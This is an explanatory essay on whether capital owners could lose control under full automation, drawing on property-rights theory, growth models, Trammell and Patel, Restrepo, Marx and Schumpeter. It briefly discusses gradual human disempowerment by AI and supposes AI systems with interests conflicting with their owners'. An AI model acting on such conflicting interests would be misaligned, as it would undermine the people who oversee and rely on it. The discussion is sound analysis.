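# Can the owners of capital lose control of the economy under advanced automation?

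## What does it mean to own capital, to control it, and to lose that control?

Capital is everything productive that someone can own, such as machines, land, software, data centres and shares in firms. Almost all production has so far needed both capital and human labour, and owners and workers have split the income. Advanced automation would upset that split. It means that machines can do nearly all productive work, including management, at lower cost than people. Economists often model the limiting case, full automation, in which production needs no human labour.

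Under advanced automation, most income would go to whoever owns the machines. That might also put the owners in charge. But owning a machine, deciding what it does and keeping it are separate, and an owner can have one without the others.

### Capital's share, and what a machine needs around it

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. In the developed world it has historically moved between 20% and 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Statisticians more often publish the labour share, the part that goes to workers. In the United States the labour share was 52.7% of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). In the early 1950s it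 was 65%, according to Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed.

Labor's share looks lower still on a broader measure. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, which counts all earnings in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half, as International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This means that other incomes grew faster than pay, not that pay fell. Only part of the other half goes to capital. The rest includes taxes on production and some of the earnings of self-employed people, which combine a reward for work with a return on assets such as a shop or van.

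These numbers fit badly with the common belief that the labour share barely moves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) still puts it at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, though from a different dataset. Much of the fall came before AI could do much office work, so it is weak evidence about what AI will do. An economy in which workers still receive about half of all income is also far from advanced automation.

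A machine earns money only if customers want its product and can pay for it, suppliers deliver the parts, and courts enforce payment. Economic coordination is the matching of production, investment, payment and demand across an economy, together with the contract enforcement this requires. Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate how much of this coordination goes unnoticed. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all contribute to the cup, most of them for their own reasons and without knowing each other. The owner of a coffee plantation relies on all these people, as well as on the banks that move the payments and the investors who paid for the ships years ago.

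Demand is the part of coordination people most often raise when discussing automation, because it now comes mainly from households. Consumer spending made up 67.6% of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026). Households get that money largely by selling their work, and advanced automation would cut off this income. But consumer spending's share of GDP can change. It was under half in 1944, when the US government rationed goods and Americans were under pressure to save. The historian Louis Hyman told Marketplace that the big spenders in the 19th century were businesses, which were investing heavily in railroads.

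### What an owner has

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights to use a thing, take the income from it, sell it, and keep other people away from it. These rights are easy to separate. A landlord gives a tenant the use of a flat but collects the rent and keeps the right to sell. A shareholder in a data-centre company gets dividends and a vote, but has no right to run her own programs on the company's servers.

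Contracts divide up many of the rights over capital, but no contract can cover everything. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) builds a theory of the firm on that observation. It separates the specific rights over an asset, which a contract lists, from the residual rights of control, which cover whatever the contract leaves open. In this theory, owning an asset means holding the residual rights. In the paper's simplest example, a printer has agreed to produce a certain number of copies of a book. The publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract has no provision for one. The printer decides whether to print more copies, because the printer owns the press.

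That right is worth money even if the printer never uses it to refuse a job. Suppose the extra run would bring the publisher $100,000 and cost $40,000 to print. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides always go ahead when both can gain, because they can renegotiate freely once the situation is clear. But because the printer could refuse, it can bargain for part of the $60,000 gain. A publisher who expects this will put less effort into promoting the book. Ownership of the press thus determines how the two split the gain, which in turn affects how much each invests beforehand. Hart later compared residual control rights to any other good in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, arguing that it is sometimes most efficient for one owner to hold them all and sometimes for several owners to split them.

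Grossman and Hart say that such control is never absolute. For example, a firm may need its lenders' permission to sell a machine that secures a loan. An owner has every right over the machine that he has not given away and that no government or other party has taken by force. This is close to formal ownership, the legally recognised right to an asset, its income and any decisions about it that no contract has assigned.

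Effective control is the ability to decide in practice what an asset does, whoever legally owns it. Grossman and Hart deliberately do not separate ownership from effective control. In their model, each firm's manager keeps the firm's entire return, so nobody runs an asset on someone else's behalf. That simplification is fair for a printer with one press, but poor for the kind of company that would matter most under advanced automation.

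Imagine a company, the example firm, that owns mines, factories and data centres and employs no workers. It is worth $10 billion, and ten thousand shareholders hold equal stakes of $1 million each. Each shareholder owns part of the firm, but only the firm owns the mines and other assets. This arrangement is ordinary today. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* says a key feature of the modern firm is that it owns essentially all the productive assets it uses. The shareholders control the firm as a group and delegate that control to a board, which delegates most of it to managers or, in this case, to AI systems.

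Owning the assets gives a firm a particular kind of control over whoever operates them. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property rights and the nature of the firm*, attribute this control to the power to dismiss. An owner can fire people one at a time and keep everything else, whereas a customer of an outside firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm, people and assets together. Hart and Moore had human workers in mind, but the same reasoning applies to AI systems. If the example firm owns the AI system that runs its mines, the board can replace that system and continue mining the next day. If it rents the system from a supplier that also owns the control centre and the mining robots, the board can only threaten to give up all of them at once.

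The power to dismiss is of little use to a board that can't tell good management from bad. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole worked this out in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over decisions, and it goes to whoever has the information. In their model a principal (the owner) and an agent (the manager) face a list of possible projects, some of them so bad that nobody would choose blindly. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. A principal who knows picks her own favourite. A principal who doesn't know, but whose agent does, approves whatever the agent suggests, since that beats doing nothing. The agent therefore makes the real choice with probability

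(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If the owner understands 5% of the decisions and the agent 95%, the agent decides about 90% of the time, and the owner's formal rights are untouched. How much this costs the owner depends on how far the two want the same things. Let *B* be what the owner gains from her favourite project, and α the probability that the agent's favourite is the same one. Before the cost of finding things out, she can expect

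*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

With the same 5% and 95%, that comes to about 0.86*B* if α is 0.9, and 0.32*B* if α is 0.3. So an owner can hand over nearly every decision and still do very well, as long as the agent's aims match hers. She could also study the projects more closely, but in the model this takes effort, and an agent who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects. Some owners will therefore rationally choose to stay ignorant.

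### Five ways to lose it

The example firm's shareholders could lose their position in at least five ways, and an institution that protects them against one may not protect them against another.

**Dilution** is a fall in an owner's share of all capital because other holdings grow faster. Take one shareholder whose $1 million stake grows by 5% a year while all the capital in the world grows by 10%. After twenty years she has about $2.65 million, and her share of the world's capital is 39% of what it was. After fifty years it is just under 10%. Nobody took anything from her. Spending her dividends while others reinvest theirs would be enough to bring this about. (In corporate finance the word usually has a narrower meaning, the drop in a shareholder's percentage of one firm when that firm issues new shares.)

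**Loss of effective control** to those who run the assets is harder to see, because the share register stays the same and the dividends may keep arriving. A single shareholder with one vote in ten thousand never had much control, but shareholders as a body lose control when they can no longer understand, check or replace whoever manages the firm. Economists would call this an agency problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to act in your interest. Small holdings make it worse. If a firm has ten thousand equal shareholders and a $50,000 investigation would raise its value by $10 million, each shareholder would gain only $1,000, so none would pay for the investigation alone.

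**Expropriation** is the taking of property by a state or another power without the owner's free consent, with or without compensation. If a government seizes data centres and pays the full market price, the shareholders lose control of the data centres but keep their wealth. If it pays nothing, they lose that wealth as well.

**Transfer after default or breakdown** can look similar to shareholders, but in a default the firm agreed to the terms beforehand. Suppose it borrowed $4 billion against its factories, then defaults because its main customers stop paying. The lenders take the factories, as the loan contract allows, even though the firm's managers may have done nothing wrong. Breakdown is more drastic. If courts and payment networks stop working, a mine belongs in practice to whoever can occupy it and keep it running, because no one will enforce the title deed.

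**Collapse of the asset's value** leaves the owners with both title and control. The shareholders still own the data centres and decide how to use them, but a new chip design has made the centres too expensive to run, and no one wants to buy their computing time. Automation itself could make some kinds of capital lose their value. Trammell and Patel give the example of a cheap family house, which contributes nothing to building robots or producing energy. Much of its price reflects an ageing building or nearness to other people, and they expect neither to be worth much in an automated economy. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

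A loss of value can lead to a loss of control. If the value of a firm's data centres collapses, the firm may breach its loan terms, which can allow its lenders to take some control from its owners.

### Compared with what, and for whom

The shareholder whose stake grew to $2.65 million suffered a relative loss, because she now has a smaller share of a larger economy. An absolute loss would leave her with less than before. Many people would gladly accept a relative loss, and they may be right to if the concern is living standards. But her say in what the economy produces depends on her share of it.

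*Gradual Disempowerment* has a similar distinction, though it concerns humans in general and the absolute version is harsher. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and purchasing power but lose economic influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues describe how absolute disempowerment could happen if AI systems outbid people for scarce land, energy and raw materials.

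The same arithmetic applies to an owner. Suppose the supply of land is fixed and its price rises in line with all the capital in the world. Over those twenty years, land becomes 6.7 times as expensive, while the shareholder's stake becomes 2.65 times as large. She can now buy only 39% as much land as before, and her share of the world's capital has also fallen to 39% of what it was. Her falling share reduces how much she can buy of any good whose supply is fixed in this way, although her growing wealth is what matters for goods that machines can make more of.

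An individual owner can lose without owners as a class losing, as when one shareholder sells out cheaply to another. Default, likewise, mostly moves assets from one set of capital owners to another. Dilution can't happen to everyone, since the shares of all capital must add up to one. If every present owner's share is falling, somebody new is acquiring capital, though who or what that is remains open. Loss of effective control, by contrast, could happen to all shareholders in all firms at the same time, with no one else gaining title to anything.

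"Owners as a class" can mean the people who own capital now, and their heirs, or the position of private owner, whoever holds it. If newcomers bought out every present owner, those people would lose control of capital, but the position would survive. If a state took over all capital and paid the owners generous pensions in return, the position would disappear, though the former owners might be quite comfortable.

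### How the present debate arose

Economists have studied ownership for decades, but the debate over whether owners would keep control of an economy run by AI is recent, and much of it has taken place in essays and blog posts. Kulveit and colleagues observe that earlier work on AI and inequality often focused on the danger that a small group of humans would end up with the power.

In an essay dated May 2024, Beren Millidge compared human owners to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution and expected their share of the economy to shrink even if property rights held. In December 2024 Rudolf Laine published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Laine argued that money would buy more once it could buy machines that replace labour, and that people without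 money would lose their main way to move up in society. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, claimed that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. Trammell and Patel later argued that, without heavy redistribution, the biggest savers and investors among those who were richest at the transition, and among their heirs, would eventually own nearly everything. In 2026 the record-low labour share led the business press to cover the division between workers and owners, but those reports concern who gets the income, not who controls the capital.

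Writers disagree partly because they have different losses in mind. Trammell and Patel are mainly concerned with formal ownership and how it would be distributed. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with effective control, and allow that people might keep receiving income from capital while having less and less say. Millidge expects human owners to suffer both kinds of loss while being richer than ever.

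## Why might full automation strengthen the owners of capital?

The argument that full automation would entrench the owners of capital starts from the idea that capital would no longer need workers. That need has always limited what owners could gain by accumulating more capital. A building firm with one driver gets little from a second excavator. If every firm buys more excavators, drivers can ask for higher pay and each excavator earns less. Self-driving excavators would remove that limit, especially if the factories that make them also ran themselves.

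### How easily machines replace workers

Economists summarise production in a formula, the production function, which turns amounts of capital and labour into an amount of output. One common version has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labour:

*Y* = [*aK*ᵖ + (1 − *a*)*L*ᵖ]¹ᐟᵖ, where *p* = 1 − 1/σ.

*Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour, and *a* the weight on capital. Suppose competition makes firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output. Capital's share of income is then

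*ak*ᵖ / (*ak*ᵖ + 1 − *a*),

where *k* is capital per worker, in units that make it equal to 1 today. If σ is above one, *p* is positive and the share rises as capital accumulates. If σ is below one, *p* is negative and the share falls. At exactly one, the share stays at *a* however much capital there is.

Let *a* be 0.4, so owners start with 40% of income, and let capital per worker rise a hundredfold. The last three columns give multiples of the starting level.

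| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Output | Pay per worker | Income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 87% | 21 | 4.6 | 0.46 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, owners have a hundred times as much capital, but their total income from it is 97% lower. With an elasticity of 2, they receive 87% of the income in an economy 21 times as large. Workers' pay rises in every row, and by more at 2 than at 0.5. So workers' share of income can drop from 60% to 13% while their pay more than quadruples.

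### From a larger share to a few large fortunes

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. The rich save a larger share of their income, and they earn better returns because they can hire better managers and have access to more investments.

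Trammell and Patel accept this account of saving and returns but think Piketty was wrong about the past. They imagine a desert where a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new oasis earns more. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that they earn less in total, and the benefit goes to everyone who uses water. Trammell and Patel think the same has been true of capital, because there were never enough workers to make good use of all of it. In their view, when the rich accumulated capital faster, they lowered their own returns and raised wages.

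Trammell and Patel offer several kinds of evidence that capital has so far been a poor substitute for labour. The capital share stayed roughly constant for a very long time, though they concede it has recently reached 44% in US business outside farming. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense only if labour was what firms were short of. Growth in the richest economies has also been steady. If machines could already have multiplied without more workers, each improvement in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate. Piketty's main evidence on the other side is that Britain and France had both less capital relative to output and a lower capital share in the mid-20th century. Trammell and Patel attribute this to other causes, such as heavy regulation of capital at the time.

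Full automation here means that every good has a machine-made version or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still have jobs, even well-paid ones, but a shortage of workers would no longer lower the return on machines, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

Income inequality would then depend on who owned the capital. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably well over 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest national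 figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Differences in saving would then increase inequality further, because ordinary differences in thrift matter far more when wealth grows fast. Suppose two owners each start with $1 million and earn 20% a year. The first reinvests 90% of the return, so the fortune grows by 18% a year. The second reinvests half, for growth of 10%. After 50 years the first has about $3.9 billion and the second about $117 million, a ratio of 33 to 1. After 23 years the first owner even spends more each year than the second. With the same habits and a 5% return, the ratio after 50 years would be only 2.6 to 1.

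Differences in returns compound in the same way. New firms often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. But founders have also built new fortunes, which has kept old ones in check. Trammell and Patel expect that to end once AI systems that someone already owns do the work of entrepreneurs. Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have caught up by giving modern equipment to underused workers, and this would no longer help them much.

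In this account, most present owners would still see their share of wealth shrink, including many people who are now comfortably rich. Even the richest and thriftiest would have to take enough risk to grow their wealth quickly without going bust. The argument also holds only if thrift lasts for generations. If the two families in the example swapped habits after 25 years, they would end up with equal wealth. Trammell and Patel answer that the rich will use trusts to limit their heirs' spending, and that AI systems may be easier to commit to a fixed policy than people are.

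### Buying talent directly

Rudolf Laine's essay of December 2024 is about what owners could do with the income they would get under full automation. Rich people can easily buy a factory, but at present they struggle to hire exceptional people. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX left it well behind. Laine gives three reasons why talent is hard to buy: rich people often can't recognise it in a field they don't know, it is very rare, and the most gifted people often care about something other than pay.

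Under full automation, anyone who could pay for the computing could run another copy of the best AI system. An investor could fund hundreds of start-ups run by AI without finding hundreds of founders. Laine concludes that people who hold significant capital when this happens would keep a lasting advantage, because outsiders could no longer beat them by being cleverer.

Hiring AI systems strengthens owners more against people without capital than against other owners. If every large investor can hire copies of the same system, none of them gains an edge over the rest. The owner of a mine must also pay whoever owns the AI system, and a supplier with no close rival could charge enough to keep much of the gain. Copying also doesn't help owners choose a system, and Laine grants that it may be hard to tell which are best. An owner who can't tell good management from bad has what Aghion and Tirole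 call formal authority, but little real authority.

### A ceiling on wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo derives a capital share of one without assuming anything about the elasticity in today's economy. His model measures machines by compute, the number of calculations they can do in a given time. It assumes that some finite amount of compute can do every kind of work, including physical work, and that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

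Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Energy production and logistics are plausible examples. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. In the long run, machines do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. People may also keep some supplementary work to themselves.

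In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replicate all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Before automation, machines and people multiplied each other's usefulness. Now their contributions simply add up. A worker earns *A* times the compute that she saves, because nobody would pay more for her than for the machine that could replace her. Labour's share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), and since *Q* grows while *H* stays put, that share goes to zero. Supplementary work doesn't rescue it, because the cost of automating that work also caps what it pays.

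Restrepo still finds that total wages would be at least as high as before. A group of workers who walled themselves off and produced as they used to would earn their old wages. If that were more than they earned in the automated economy, output would rise when they left, which can't happen in an efficient economy. The argument fails if production also needs something else in fixed supply, such as land, because the walled-off workers would have to compete with the machines for it. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, as AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

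Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms and describe the results as predictions for a world where computing resources are abundant. That condition would be hard to meet. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for a human brain. If replicating each of five billion workers took 10¹⁷, labour's share would fall below 1% only once the world's compute reached about 5 × 10²⁸ calculations a second. That is about 50 million times Restrepo's figure for current compute, 10²¹, which rests on an estimate for early 2023. Better software could do a person's work with much less compute than a brain seems to use. Labour's share would then collapse far sooner, and wages would hit a lower ceiling.

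### Does the evidence support an elasticity above one?

In the past, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has mostly been below one. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which averaged 0.9. The paper attributes that figure to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and a common omission in the equations that researchers estimate. Without those problems, the average is 0.3. In the formula above, if capital rose a hundredfold at an elasticity of 0.3, owners would receive about 1/70,000 of all income, though they would have stopped investing long before that.

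These estimates are good evidence for Trammell and Patel's view of history, but weak evidence about full automation, because they come from economies in which nearly every machine needed people to run it, repair it or sell what it made. Nobody has measured the elasticity for machines that need no people at all. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that substitution could plausibly become easy once robots can do enough of what workers do. But he objects that this argument covers only technology and leaves out the supply of capital and the demand for it.

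The complaint matters because the hundredfold rise in capital was an assumption, and someone would have to save enough to build it. If machines alone can make machines, the stock grows at a rate of *sA* − *δ* a year, where *s* is the fraction of output that owners reinvest, *A* is how many new machines one machine can build in a year, and *δ* is the fraction that wears out or becomes obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite a loss of 30% a year for the chips that run AI. At that rate, if a machine could build only half a machine a year, owners would have to reinvest 60% of output to keep the stock from shrinking. If it could build two, they would have to reinvest 15%. So the capital share approaches one only if capital substitutes easily for labor and owners can add machines faster than they lose them. The second condition depends on engineering as well as on how much owners reinvest.

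### Would people still pay for people?

Some goods need a human by definition. A robot might play the violin perfectly and still not give what some listeners want from a concert. Trammell took up this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and the strongest version of it there is a small piece of arithmetic. Let a person's satisfaction be

10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴸ),

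where *K* is now the amount of machine-made goods she consumes and *L* the amount of human-made ones. She could live very well with no human-made goods at all, since they add at most 1 unit of satisfaction and the machine-made ones up to 10. Now hold *L* at 1 and let prices follow what one more unit of each is worth to her. When *K* is 1, she spends 9% of her budget on human work. When *K* is 5 she spends 52%, and when *K* is 10 she spends 99%. Machine-made goods have become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing.

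In this economy, nearly all income could go to workers even if owners had machines that do everything a person can. Trammell doubts that this would happen, mainly because the machine-made good in the example never changes. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would run out of uses for more horses and yurts and eventually spend everything on songs. Instead, inventors came up with cars and telephones. The original Coca-Cola had over half the US soft drink market in 1940 and has under a fifth now, because rivals kept inventing other drinks. AI systems could presumably invent new goods faster than people have.

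Human services also take up time. As other entertainment improves, people give up more to spend an evening at a merely pleasant concert, and they might turn it down even if it were free. Rich people who compete for status may prefer owning more than their neighbours to employing more servants. Trammell concludes that a taste for human work would probably slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it. That guess is reasonable, but it rests on analogies, and nobody can yet observe what people want once machines provide everything else. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US GDP today. If spending did shift towards human performance, much of it might go to a few stars, who would soon own capital themselves.

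### If land runs short

Natural resources might replace workers as the scarce input, because robots need metal, energy and land. If robots can't easily do without these, the relevant elasticity of substitution is between machines and natural resources, and the table applies again with natural resources in place of labour. If that elasticity is below one, adding robots would lower the return on robots and raise rents.

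Natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income today, according to Trammell and Patel, and that share shows few signs of recovering from its long decline. They expect it to stay low for a long time, though it would presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever filled the world. Because land counts as capital here, a rise in the share would move income from people who own machines to people who own land and mines, not to workers. It would also bring back the self-correction that full automation removed, since the investors who save the most could no longer outgrow everyone else by building more machines. The example firm, which owns mines, would do better than a company that owns only data centres.

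### Does more income mean more control?

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways to share out income after AGI by how much control each gives citizens over the machines. People who live on a basic income paid from taxes can influence the machines only by voting for politicians. If a public fund owns shares in the firms, the state can also vote as a shareholder. If citizens hold the shares themselves, they can vote directly, unless the shares carry no votes. For the most direct control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a switch that turns off particular machines.

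The same distinctions apply to people who are already rich. Someone with non-voting shares could receive a growing part of the world's income but have no vote on how the companies are run. If the example firm's profits rise tenfold, each of its shareholders gets ten times the dividend but still has one vote in ten thousand.

Concentrated ownership would help owners here. None of the example firm's small shareholders would pay for the $50,000 investigation alone, but it would bring $1 million to someone who owned a tenth of the firm. So if Trammell and Patel are right that capital will gather in fewer hands, the remaining owners will have more reason to watch whoever runs their assets, and enough votes to intervene. The trusts that keep a fortune together work against this, because an heir who may neither sell the assets nor spend much of the income lacks most of an owner's rights, and trustees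 or AI systems make the decisions.

All these models also assume secure property, so whoever owns a machine at the start of the year still owns it at the end and collects what it earned. Jan Kulveit has criticised that assumption, and Trammell and Patel themselves think a state could tax capital heavily enough to stop the concentration. Restrepo lists policing and national security as possible examples of the bottleneck work that machines would eventually do, but his model doesn't address whose orders those machines would follow.

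## What do theories of capital say about how owners lose power?

Growth models assume that owners control their capital, but several writers have tried to explain why they do. Karl Marx thought this control depended on a class of people who had to work for wages, while Joseph Schumpeter thought it depended on business owners introducing new products and methods. Jonathan Nitzan and Shimshon Bichler attribute it to the power to stop other people from producing, and Katharina Pistor attributes it to law. If any of them is right, owners can lose their capital even if all the machines keep working.

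### If nobody has to work for wages

Marx argued in *Wage Labour and Capital* that a cotton-spinning machine becomes capital only under certain social conditions, above all the existence of a class that has nothing to sell except its ability to work. On this view, capital is a relation between people in which one group commands the labour of another through its ownership of things like the machine.

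Marx thought the value of goods came from the labour time needed to make them. Suppose a worker takes six hours of a ten-hour day to produce the value of her wage. The other four hours are surplus labour, the source of profit. A machine passes on to its products only the value that went into making it, but it can raise profit by cutting the six hours to three.

Under full automation nobody sells labour, so there is no surplus labour, and by Marx's definition the machines are no longer capital. Yet if an owner has 100 machines, each builds two more in a year, and 30 wear out, she will have 270. Marx distinguished useful things from value, so he could answer that she has gained only useful things, but a lack of value needn't make her poorer or weaker. The labour theory of value therefore does little to help us judge whether she would keep her machines. Marx's account of how property changes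 hands is more useful, and much of it can be accepted without that theory.

Marx's preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) gives the general version. A society's productive forces include its tools and scientific knowledge, and its relations of production are, in legal terms, its property relations. Marx argued that property relations at first help the productive forces grow but later hold them back, and an era of revolution then begins. He added that no social order falls before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for.

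On Marx's account, fast growth protects owners, because private ownership isn't holding production back if private firms keep building better machines and using them. It would be if the owners of data centres and AI patents left idle a lot of capacity that other people could have used. But Marx gave no way to measure how much more production can grow under an existing form of ownership. Russian factory owners lost their factories after 1917, while British owners, in a far more developed economy, kept most of theirs. A defender could reply that private ownership returned to Russia in the 1990s, but owners could hardly use a rule that allows seventy-year exceptions to predict whether they will keep their property.

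In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx argued that workers would eventually dispossess the capitalists. In his account, peasants and craftsmen first lost their land and tools through force. Competition then takes firms from smaller capitalists: "One capitalist always kills many." The survivors bring workers together in ever larger enterprises, where the work itself teaches them to act together, and eventually they take over. Marx expected this takeover to be quicker and less violent than the original seizure of land and tools, because the mass of the people would be dispossessing a few owners rather than the reverse.

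Trammell and Patel expect capital to gather in fewer hands under full automation, much as Marx expected under capitalism. But production would no longer bring workers together. The example firm employs nobody, so no strike can close its mines. People without capital would still have their numbers, and they might also have votes or the threat of revolt, which is central to Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of why elites share power.

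A much smaller group than Marx had in mind might be able to carry out the transfer. Anyone who seized a Victorian factory also needed people who could run it, but an army unit, a state agency or a few managers who gained control of the example firm's AI systems would get the operators along with the machines. The AI systems are in roughly the position of Marx's workers, since they do the work and own nothing. But his argument would apply to them only if they had interests of their own that conflicted with the owners' interests.

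Marx came closest to imagining full automation in *The Fragment on Machines*, part of the notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published. In it, an automatic system of machinery does the work, and the human being stands beside it as a "watchman and regulator". Output comes to depend much more on the state of science than on hours worked. Capital reduces labour time as far as possible, yet labour time remains its measure of wealth. Marx concluded that production for exchange would break down, and that the machines would still be useful after they ceased to be capital.

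Marx still gave workers a role here, although the passage looks like a forecast that owners will lose their position without anyone taking it from them. A few pages later, he wrote that the mass of workers "must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour".

Heinrich (2013), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, argues that the breakdown doesn't follow. Marx reasoned that as direct labour shrank, it would stop being the main source of wealth, that labour time would then no longer measure wealth, and that production based on exchange would therefore collapse. Heinrich's objections include these:

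- Capitalists replace a worker only when the machine adds less to the cost of each item than it saves in wages, so there is a limit to replacement.
- The labour that went into making the machine still counts towards the value of what it produces.
- Even if value became hard to measure, Marx gave no reason why production would collapse.

Heinrich thinks Marx overlooked these gaps because he expected the economic crisis of 1857 to bring a revolution. The crisis soon ended, and capitalist production emerged stronger. By the time of *Capital*, Marx treated the same facts as a puzzle with a simple answer. Owners who care only about value keep making their goods cheaper because the same process increases their surplus. *Marx against Marx*, another close reading, also treats the passage as inconsistent with the rest of his thought.

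Heinrich's first two objections are weaker under advanced automation. Machines are then cheaper than people at nearly everything, so comparing their cost with wages hardly limits replacement. If machines also make the machines, the human labour behind them lies further in the past. But the third objection still holds, because nothing in the passage explains how a problem with measuring value would take a machine away from its owner.

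A less famous remark in the same passage, that idle machinery loses its usefulness without passing its value on to any product, may matter more to the owner of a data centre. Interruptions therefore cost more as an economy relies more on machinery. Trammell and Patel cite a loss of 30% a year for AI chips, and at that rate $1 billion of chips loses $300 million in an idle year. Anyone who can cut off a firm's electricity can impose that loss, even if the firm has no workers who could strike.

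### If progress no longer needs owners

Schumpeter agreed with Marx that capitalism tended to destroy itself, but he thought its success would be the cause. His argument in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) starts with the entrepreneur, the person who gets a new product or method into use. This is hard because it lies outside routine and because people resist it. Lenders refuse to finance the new thing, customers refuse to buy it, and sometimes people attack whoever is trying to make it. Entrepreneurs who succeed join the owning class and renew it, while families that leave active business drop out within a generation or two. The class therefore depends on its active members for both its income and its social position.

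Schumpeter thought the entrepreneur's work was already becoming routine. Teams of specialists were producing new technology to order, and customers had got used to new goods. He compared the entrepreneur to the medieval knight, whose skill had supported a ruling class until mechanised warfare made knights unnecessary. If economic progress became fully automatic, he expected owners to earn only administrators' wages, plus some monopoly gains for a while. A bureaucracy would run industry, and socialism would follow with little need for agitators.

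Laine's essay starts from nearly the same premise as Schumpeter's argument but reaches the opposite conclusion, that outsiders could no longer displace the owners. Schumpeter would see this as a weakness, because the owners' class would have stopped recruiting new members.

Laine's side has the better argument about income, at least if machines can build machines. Schumpeter expected profit and interest to fall towards zero once there were no innovations left to make. But a machine that can build more than its own replacement gives its owner a return without any innovation. Schumpeter's point about social position doesn't depend on returns disappearing, because owners could receive nearly all income and still struggle to explain what they contribute.

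The economist Richard Langlois (2026) argues that Schumpeter was wrong about innovation because he confused two kinds of knowledge. Science can sometimes replace habit. Until the end of the 18th century, for example, doctors did almost nothing to keep people with smallpox away from others, and it took something like the germ theory of disease to change that. But guessing what customers may want, or seeing how to recombine existing technologies, takes knowledge of particular circumstances that nobody can calculate in advance. Langlois suspects that Schumpeter generalised too far from cases like smallpox. He also mentions that Schumpeter may have meant the march into socialism as a kind of satire.

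That is a strong objection to the idea that committees can plan innovation, but a weaker one against AI systems that could talk to customers, try out thousands of products and learn from the failures. Such systems would gain local knowledge by trial and error, as entrepreneurs do. Innovation would then be automated even though it could not be calculated in advance, and human owners would lose their function much as Schumpeter expected, though for a different reason.

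Schumpeter also argued that shareholding weakens the will to defend property. The owner of a factory might fight and even die for it, but hardly anyone would do that for a parcel of shares. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had already described how ownership was separating from control in large American companies, and James Burnham had predicted that managers would become the new ruling class. Schumpeter worried about who would defend the owners, because salaried executives come to think like employees, while small shareholders rarely take part in running the company and many come to resent it.

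Suppose a government offers each of the example firm's shareholders $900,000 for a stake worth $1 million. To save the other $100,000, a shareholder would have to organise thousands of strangers to defend mines she has never seen, so many would probably take the money. Schumpeter pointed out that small and medium-sized firms gave private property a political base, because their owners, with their dependants and connections, made up a lot of votes. The example firm has no staff to vote with its shareholders, so it would also have few supporters outside.

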